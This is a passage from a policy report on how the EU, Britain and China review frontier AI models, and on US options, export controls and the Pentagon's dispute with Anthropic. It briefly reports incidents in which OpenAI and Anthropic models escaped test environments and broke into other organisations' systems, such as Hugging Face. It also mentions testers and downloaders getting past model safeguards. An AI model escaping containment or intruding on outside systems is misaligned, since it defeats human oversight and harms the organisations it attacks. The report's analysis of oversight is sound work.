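The Act describes these duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to show developers how to meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of systemic-risk models.

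Under the safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework and, for each model, a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It normally sends the report by the day of release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral has signed the Code but had no published safety framework in June 2026, so the AI Office may hold one that the public cannot read.

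The Commission lists 21 companies as having signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would hold back innovation. The large Chinese developers are not on the list.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act imposes the underlying duties whether or not a company signs. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. One that has not signed must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the words of *Article 55*. Meta therefore had to manage its risks, though it could choose how to prove that it did. This makes the Code more durable than the White House accord, because a careful signatory knows that a rival selling in Europe has the same legal duties even if it never signed.

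### What changed in August 2026

For the first year, the European Commission could not punish a developer that neglected these duties. It held private "technical compliance dialogues" with companies instead. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but it still describes the dialogues as "a first tool of choice".

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | To check compliance | Demand documents, and fine a company that ignores the request or misleads officials |
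| Evaluation | When the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so |
| Requested measures | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Tell the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Interim measures | When there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | Keep the model off the market |
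| Fine | After an intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* lists the grounds for an evaluation. An alert from the Commission's panel of outside scientists can also prompt one. If an evaluation gives "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk, the Commission can demand that the developer reduce it. Oddly, the European Commission's *Article 93* does not attach that condition to withdrawing or recalling a model, a much harsher step. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal or recall.

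The maximum fine is large by American standards. It is three per cent of annual turnover, or about eleven days of sales, while the top Illinois fine is about six hours of sales at Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access officials can demand for an evaluation. This can include access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Officials can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer turn off logging so that it cannot watch how they test. OpenAI promised its outside assessors this kind of access but delivered only part of it, whereas European officials could demand it without depending on a developer's promise.

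The same regulation comes closest to giving the EU a veto before release. It lets the Commission keep a model off the market before formally opening a case, but only after an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. Danger alone does not justify such a finding, though officials could cite the broad duty to reduce systemic risks. They would also have to learn about the danger early, and the Code does not require a company to send its report well before launch.

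The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

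For now, the office can draw on the panel of 60 scientists described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Some members work closely with the developers they might have to examine. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, runs Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. Before appointing an expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months.

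News reports of a delay to Europe's AI Act refer to its rules for high-risk systems. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved those rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, but did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments also ban AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

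### The first cases under the Act

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety. About twenty companies got questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the second figure as more than thirty. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

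OpenAI and Anthropic then faced questions about incidents that summer in which their models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was studying the answers. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had not announced that it had evaluated or restricted any model, or fined any company over one.

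The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, and any case against the two companies will have to address this exemption. Some lawyers think it covers the escapes, since they happened during tests. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, which quotes the official in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expects this reading to cause the first legal battles.

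Another theory from Bloomberg's sources is that the escapes revealed a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, because it covers risks that stem from a model's development. But a developer has those duties because it offers a model on the market, and the attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased one. If the companies win this argument, the EU will have little power over models that developers keep for their own use, which Amodei's plan of November 2026 is also meant to cover. If the Commission wins, it could supervise some of the riskiest work without a new law, but might also provoke President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

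### Britain's testers and the missing bill

Britain has experienced testers but no power to make developers use them. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit, to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and employs mostly technical experts. The minister Kanishka Narayan said in a March 2026 answer to Parliament, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that its purpose was "to deepen our understanding of frontier AI risks". His description did not include licensing or blocking models.

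A typical test begins when a developer offers the institute access to a model before release. The institute's researchers measure dangerous abilities, such as skill in hacking or biology, and may try to get past the model's safeguards. They send their findings to the developer, which decides whether to fix any problems, delay the model or release it unchanged.

How much access testers get depends on what each developer agrees to. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given the British institute and its American counterpart early versions of its safeguards, models without those safeguards, and scores from the software that flags dangerous requests. This is much more than an ordinary customer gets, and it lets testers see which defences an attack has beaten. But the memoranda that Britain has signed with leading developers are not legally binding, so a company can offer less next time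 or hand over a model only a few days before launch.

The institute publishes more than the American government has under Executive Order 14409. It gives away its testing software, Inspect, and in late 2024 it released joint reports with the American institute on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* mostly combines results from many models, which helps readers follow the technology as a whole but not judge a particular product. The public often learns that the institute tested a model only from the developer's own safety report. The OECD lists a platform on which invited foreign partners can run standardised evaluations with the British government.

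The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After Labour won, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute more independent of ministers. The government postponed the bill in 2025, reportedly in part to stay close to the Trump administration.

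The bill was still missing from the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's plans for the new session of Parliament (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Ministers had earlier promised new duties for AI developers. One of the 37 bills in the speech would instead support "sandboxes", which temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses can try out new products, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

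Britain's access therefore depends on American developers and, increasingly, on the American government. If the secret US framework stops companies from sharing unreleased models abroad, Britain has no legal right to demand access. The EU could at least threaten to fine a developer or remove its model from the European market.

### How a chatbot gets registered in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, administers China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services for the Chinese public that have "public-opinion attributes or social-mobilization capability", as AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* translates the phrase. This wording is broad enough to cover most public chatbots.

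1. The company works out which procedure applies. If it runs its own model or one that it has fine-tuned, it must complete the full procedure, called filing. If it only connects its product to a model that has already passed, it completes a simpler registration with a local office.
2. The company tests the service against an official security standard, or hires somebody to do so, and writes a report.
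3. It submits the report, with other documents, to the CAC's provincial office. Separately, it files a description of its algorithm with the central CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing".
4. Officials read the documents and can put their own questions to the model. A full filing then goes to the national office.
5. A service that passes gets a number, which the company must display prominently together with the model's name, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

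The security standard of February 2024 covers the training data, the model, the company's protective measures and the assessment itself, according to Morrison Foerster. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of questions from a forbidden list and no more than 5 per cent from a permitted list. People also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which 96 per cent must be acceptable. A national standard on the same subjects took effect in November 2025.

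The whole process has no published time limit. Officials have 30 working days to handle the algorithm filing once the documents are complete, but the rules on generative AI set no deadline for the main review. Companies have commonly reported that it takes several months. As under any licensing system, the company has to keep waiting if officials are slow.

China's generative AI registry has grown quickly. The table combines official totals and additions from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, an earlier Digital Policy Alert entry and AppInChina.

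| | Services filed | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| Added in January and February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| Added in March and April | 72 | 49 |
| Added in May and June | 120 | 68 |
| Total on 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

The CAC therefore completed about 40 full filings a month in the first half of 2026. America's CAISI had completed roughly that many evaluations in total by May 2026. The CAC can work this fast partly because companies do most of the testing and partly because the questions are standardised. Searching a new frontier model for unknown abilities takes much more work.

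### Censorship, consumer protection and dangerous abilities

The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the political system or divide the country, and the promotion of terrorism, violence and obscenity. The next three cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as stealing trade secrets, and harm to other people's rights, including their health and privacy. The last covers inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need special care, such as medical advice.

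Some of this is political censorship. A chatbot could fail for accurately answering a question about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Other parts resemble ordinary consumer protection, and a European or American regulator might want similar tests for privacy or bad medical advice.

Very little of the standard concerns the dangers that CAISI and the British institute look for. It advises companies to pay attention to longer-term risks, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help write malware or make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for them. A model could satisfy the examiners on all 31 risks and still be able to find serious flaws in widely used software, because nobody has to measure that ability. The refusal test measures only a model's safeguards, and if the company releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can try to train the model to stop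 refusing.

The procedure also begins only when a company offers a service to the Chinese public, not when it trains a model or uses one internally. A developer could keep a powerful hacking model for its own staff without filing anything under these rules.

China has since added rules of both kinds. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes newer measures that forbid content endangering national security or spreading rumours, and forbid companies from offering virtual companions to minors. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the government to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Officials could cite that clause to justify testing for dangerous abilities, but it does not itself create a test.

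### Comparing the three systems

| | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The developer, then the AI Office or experts it appoints | The AI Security Institute | The company or a hired assessor, then the CAC |
| When | The developer before and after release, officials when they choose | Usually before release, if the developer agrees | Before the service opens to the public |
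| Power over the model | Can demand access, fine the developer, and restrict or recall the model | None | Can keep the service from opening |
| Public record | Signatories of the Code, but few details about models | Some reports, and results combined from many models | Registered services, but no test results |

These systems are most useful as evidence of what governments can get companies to do. Britain has persuaded foreign companies to hand over unreleased models without a law requiring it. The EU has got most leading American developers to accept legal duties and a common code, although Meta objected and some companies have launched products later in Europe. China has put nearly a thousand services through a compulsory check before release, and its developers have kept producing strong models. This weakens the claim that a compulsory check must stop an AI industry, but testing for dangerous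 abilities would be harder and might take longer.

The comparison is much less useful for judging which system makes people safest. The three governments oversee some of the same companies, so each benefits from the others' work. If British testers find a weakness and Anthropic fixes it before release, European users are safer too, but no statistic would show Britain's contribution. The attack on Hugging Face also isn't evidence for or against European enforcement, because it happened a few weeks before the Commission's powers began.

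The governments also have different ways to put pressure on companies. The EU can threaten to shut a developer out of a rich market of about 450 million people. Britain has a smaller market and relies on being helpful to developers. Chinese companies need their government's goodwill for much more than registration, so they might obey informal instructions even without the filing rules. The leading developers are within reach of American courts and inspectors. If Congress created a right to demand a model's weights, like the EU's, the United States could probably use it more effectively than the EU can.

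## Who should hold the power to review

If Congress created a right to inspect AI models, it would also have to choose who uses that right. Finding out what a model can do takes technical skill and sometimes secret information. Somebody then has to decide whether to hold the model back, and the best tester may be a poor choice to make that decision, which can cost a company billions of dollars.

The table compares the candidates as they stood in late 2026. It uses the name CAISI, although the administration renamed that body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn.

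| | Expertise | Access to secrets | Independence | Openness | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Strong, but the centre is tiny | Some, through other agencies | Weak | Public reports until June 2026 | The Commerce Secretary and the White House |
| Security agencies | Strongest on hacking | Full | Weak | Very little | The president |
| A new regulator | It would have to hire experts | Up to Congress | Up to Congress | Up to Congress | Courts, and anyone who can dismiss its head |
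| Licensed private auditors | Strong | Whatever the developer shows them | Weak while developers choose and pay them | Redacted reports | The agency that licenses them |
| States | Little | None | Strong | Strong | Congress and the courts |
| Courts | Strong on evidence, weak on AI | Judges can read secret evidence in private | Strongest | Written opinions | Higher courts |

### CAISI's money, leadership and independence

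CAISI has the best claim to do the testing because it has worked with leading developers since 2024. But its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. CAISI's annual budget is less than Anthropic took in on an average day in 2025.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House asked the director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The next director resigned after a few months. In early November the head of CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was still filling in.

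In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models privately. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but CAISI had not resumed publishing them by November.

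More recently, officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press on condition of anonymity. Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

That reply is somewhat persuasive, because independence had not given CAISI much influence. A national security memo that the White House published in June mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out. But the extra money had not arrived by November, and a tester that can lose its director within days has good reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Publishing the results would reduce this risk. The federal car-safety agency publishes its crash-test data, so outsiders can notice if it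 goes easy on a manufacturer. Nobody outside the government can check CAISI this way while its reports stay private.

### Security agencies and their rivals

Some of the work needs secrecy. To judge whether a model would give a foreign spy agency a new way into American networks, a tester has to know what that agency can already do. The NSA knows this better than any civilian office, which is a good reason for the executive order to have the NSA's director set the threshold for covered models. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so a model that excels at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. The NSA may prefer to keep secret some of the flaws such a model finds.

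The other security bodies also have problems. Cairncross helped lead the government's response to Mythos and put the June order into effect, although senators had questioned his lack of cybersecurity experience before confirming him. In November the White House replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. A person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would help hospitals and utilities repair flaws found in a review, faced proposed cuts to its budget and staff.

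The agencies also compete with each other. Some officials complained that the June order told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its power and get more resources. The company may value CAISI's skill, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer a reviewer that cannot block a release.

Trump has since put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, which also includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that with these appointments the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and giving less attention to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A security agency has little reason to look for harms in those areas, so its testers could do the classified part of a review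 without running the whole review.

### A new regulator, private auditors, states and courts

Congress could avoid these rivalries by creating a new office. The FRONTIER Act would do so in a single line of its definitions, under which the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary for AI Security. Unlike the department's other under secretaries, this one would not need a Senate vote. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire experts, yet the office would have to write its main rules within 180 days. The June draft had instead built on CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical staff above the usual federal scale.

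Restoring that money and requiring a Senate vote would make the office more capable and somewhat more independent. A fixed term for its head might help less. Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, although the law allowed presidents to remove them only for specified causes.

Licensed auditors can hire experts faster than a government office, but developers can limit their access or stop using them. Auditors are better suited to supplying evidence than to holding the power to block models. States are free of White House control and can sue when federal officials prefer not to. But they have no access to classified information, and Congress can override their laws.

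Judges are the hardest reviewers for a president to pressure, but they cannot test a model and often defer to officials on national security. At a May 2026 hearing over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, two of three appeals judges questioned whether the court could second-guess Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

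The candidates could share the work. A properly funded civilian centre could test the models with help from the NSA and private auditors. A Senate-confirmed official outside the Pentagon could order a short hold on a model's release, and a judge could decide whether to extend it. Each would do what it does best, and no single appointee could both produce the evidence and keep a model off the market for long.

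### Whether export law covered the June order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped two Anthropic models without any such arrangement. It told Anthropic by letter that the company now needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department can impose such a requirement on one company without first publishing a rule, and had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

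According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreign nationals of every country and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

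An export normally means sending something abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. For example, if an engineer in California shows a Chinese colleague the design of a controlled chip, the law treats this as an export to China.

It is much less clear that using a chatbot counts as a release. A customer types a request, Anthropic's servers run the model, and the customer receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

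The government's best counterargument is that a rival can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes use it to reconstruct the human-readable source code. By the same reasoning, the risk of distillation probably does not make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

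Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority "facially plausible" but distinguishes three things it might control. Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees, not its ordinary customers. Such controls could also shut out researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

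The government could also try to control particular answers, since export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as hacking software. To justify banning all foreign use on that ground, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop those answers, which the two sides disputed.

The third possibility is to control any use of the model from abroad. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. On these arguments, the rules suit an order about weights but are a poor fit for the order Anthropic received. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the department's theory, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

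Export law also gives a company little protection if officials apply it too broadly. The 2018 export statute exempts most decisions made under it from the general law that lets companies challenge federal agencies in court. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentator who supports AI oversight called export law the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available.

### Licensing without a new statute

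An agency would need much clearer authority than this to make every developer get permission before releasing a frontier model. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency cannot decide a matter of vast economic and political importance unless Congress has clearly authorised it to. The court used the doctrine in 2022 to rule that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an old clean-air law to push the country's electricity supply away from coal.

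A licensing system for AI would almost certainly raise a "major question", meaning an issue so significant that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide it. Mark and Scher (2025) consider approval before release a sound policy, but they conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law.

The Defense Production Act would probably not give the government the power to keep an AI model off the market. Biden used it to demand reports from developers, and Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use it to make Anthropic supply the Pentagon on the government's terms. Collecting information and compelling a sale are both quite different from blocking a release.

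Under the doctrine, a general licensing rule is easier to challenge in court than a letter to one company, because the rule requires authority over a whole industry. An administration without a statute therefore has a legal reason to act case by case, which gives developers less warning of what officials want.

Even with a new statute, an agency might act too slowly. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and answer them before the rule takes effect, and Mark and Scher warn that this timetable may not suit AI. Congress could reduce the delay by writing the first thresholds into the law and letting the agency update them through a faster process.

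### When free speech would limit review

A new statute would also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Blocking a model may count as a prior restraint, depending on which part of the model a court considers speech.

The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to export an encryption program called Snuffle. He won in the lower courts, largely because programmers read source code to exchange ideas. The appeals court did not extend that reasoning to object code, and its decision is not binding today. Mark and Scher think model weights resemble object code, because they are instructions to a machine and nobody reads them to learn another person's thoughts. They expect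 courts to protect training algorithms that researchers discuss, and text that people write with a model.

Research has the strongest protection. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified a prior restraint. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that disclosure would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" before a court could block it. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. If it had ordered them not to publish their findings, it would probably have had to meet Stewart's test.

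Licensing a model's release is easier to defend than banning research papers. If a court thinks a licensing system restricts speech, Mark and Scher write, the system needs four safeguards:

1. The law has to set clear standards for approving or refusing a licence.
2. Officials have to decide promptly.
3. The applicant has to be able to go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

Courts require less justification for a law that is neutral about what people say. A rule based on whether a model can break into computers could fall into this category, because it concerns what the model does. A rule against giving instructions for a biological weapon looks more like a restriction on content, so the government would have to show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which preventing mass killing clearly is. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful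 legal training to terrorist groups, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Courts would almost certainly strike down a licence that depended on a model's political opinions.

By these standards, the June letter was a poor way to control a model. It contained no test that Anthropic could pass, set no date for a decision and left the company to apply for permission. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill falls short on the first two safeguards because it has no pass mark and no deadline. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to meeting all four safeguards, though its limit on court review of provisional orders is a weakness.

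### What officials might demand in return for a release

Officials could also use a power to review models for purposes unrelated to safety. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, warns that an administration that controls a company's revenue can "extract concessions" from it. Officials might begin by asking a developer to prove that its model won't help build a cyberweapon, and later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel points to China, where regulators turned a light registration requirement into a licensing system that also enforces the government's political values.

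The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best American evidence for this warning, although it did not involve a review. The Pentagon accepted the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

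On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it did not, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, noted that these threats contradict each other, since the second would treat the company as essential to national security.

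Anthropic refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered defence contractors to stop doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. He also named it a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different conclusions.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
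|---|---|---|
| What the law requires | A risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | A risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | A chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | Struck down this designation, Trump's general ban and the contractor boycott | Let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts |

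The two courts can both be right about the designations, because they applied differently worded laws. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that they had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but thought motive irrelevant. The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin saw retaliation for public criticism, while the appeals judges saw only a failed negotiation.

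Lin had strong evidence. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The government first said that Anthropic could reach Claude through a back door after delivering it, then backed away from that claim and cited a lack of "trust" instead. Officials also kept negotiating with the company they had called a threat. But the appeals judges noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed.

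The government's side has a reasonable point about purchasing. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that courts should review national security decisions but thinks Lin paid too little attention to what the Pentagon needs from a supplier it relies on. An army can't plan around software that might refuse an order. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own vendors, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another.

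The appeals ruling reaches well beyond Anthropic, however. Under the court's reading of the law, the government could call an online software provider a supply-chain risk because the provider can cut off a customer who does not pay, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that officials could use the law against any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions they dislike. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

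Loesel would keep testing voluntary and leave it with CAISI. That would not have helped Anthropic, which shared its models voluntarily and still faced the Pentagon's ban in February and the export order in June. A power to block releases would be much stronger than the leverage officials already have, because a company could not sell a blocked model to anyone. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but it could still refuse the Pentagon because it had other customers, and its valuation reportedly passed $900 billion afterwards.

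An official who wants something from a developer as a customer should not also decide when the developer can release its next product. This is a strong reason not to let the Pentagon hold the power to delay models. The American AI Security Act would assign reviews to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. Emil Michael, who sits on the new task force, also negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the four-page memo.

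Officials can also use their discretion to favor friends. The executive order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* reports that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to contact agencies early to improve their chances. Large developers with good access to the White House may prefer a discretionary system to a statute, since they can influence officials more easily than small rivals can.

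### Guards against abuse

According to Rozenshtein, Amodei wants any power to block models to include protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The usual protections are published standards, deadlines, written reasons, review by a judge and disclosure to Congress. The Anthropic cases provide some evidence of how well these protections would work.

Published standards would make it harder for officials to add an unrelated demand, because they would have to name the test that a model failed. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut off a model whenever anybody reports a vulnerability, and published standards would help to answer that too. But the wording has to be precise, because the supply-chain law had a published definition and the appeals court still read one broad verb in it to cover ordinary safety training.

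Deadlines and quick court review limit how much officials can gain by threatening to delay a model. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $10 million. If officials can hold a model for 200 days, the developer might give up almost $2 billion to avoid the hold. A 30-day limit reduces this to $300 million, and a judge who can lift an unjustified hold in five days reduces it to $50 million. A company facing the smaller loss is much more likely to refuse an improper demand.

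Emergency exceptions can undo this protection. The law that the appeals court applied requires officials to notify a supplier and hear its response before acting, unless there is an urgent national security need. Hegseth declared such a need, but the Pentagon then gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. If officials can use an exception so loosely, they will probably use it in most disputes. A statute could make an emergency order expire within days unless a judge agrees that the danger is real.

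Officials should also have to give their reasons before they act. The memo in the California case helped Anthropic because Lin could compare it with what officials had said and done, including their continued interest in a contract. A written finding gives less protection if a court accepts it too readily. Hegseth also signed a statement that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the appeals judges upheld it on the ground that he could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of each use of Claude.

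Court review has been thorough but slow. Judge Lin gave final judgment six months after Trump's ban. The appeals court took 200 days even on an expedited schedule, and in April it refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges' interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The June shutdown lasted only 19 days, so an ordinary lawsuit would have ended long after the models returned. A court reviewing a held model would need technical advisers with security clearances and a duty to rule within days.

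Congress can look for patterns that no single lawsuit would reveal, such as whether one company's models wait longer than everyone else's. It should not depend on officials' goodwill for this information. A law could require the reviewer to tell the relevant committees, in secret if necessary, about every hold, the reasons for it and anything the developer agreed to in return. Members of both parties would need to receive these reports, because a president's own party may be reluctant to ask about the holds.

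## What tests before release can and cannot find

The decision to hold back a model will depend mostly on tests, whoever reviews it. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability or that somebody can get past its safeguards, but it cannot prove that the model has no dangerous abilities or that nobody can get past its safeguards.

### What government testers do

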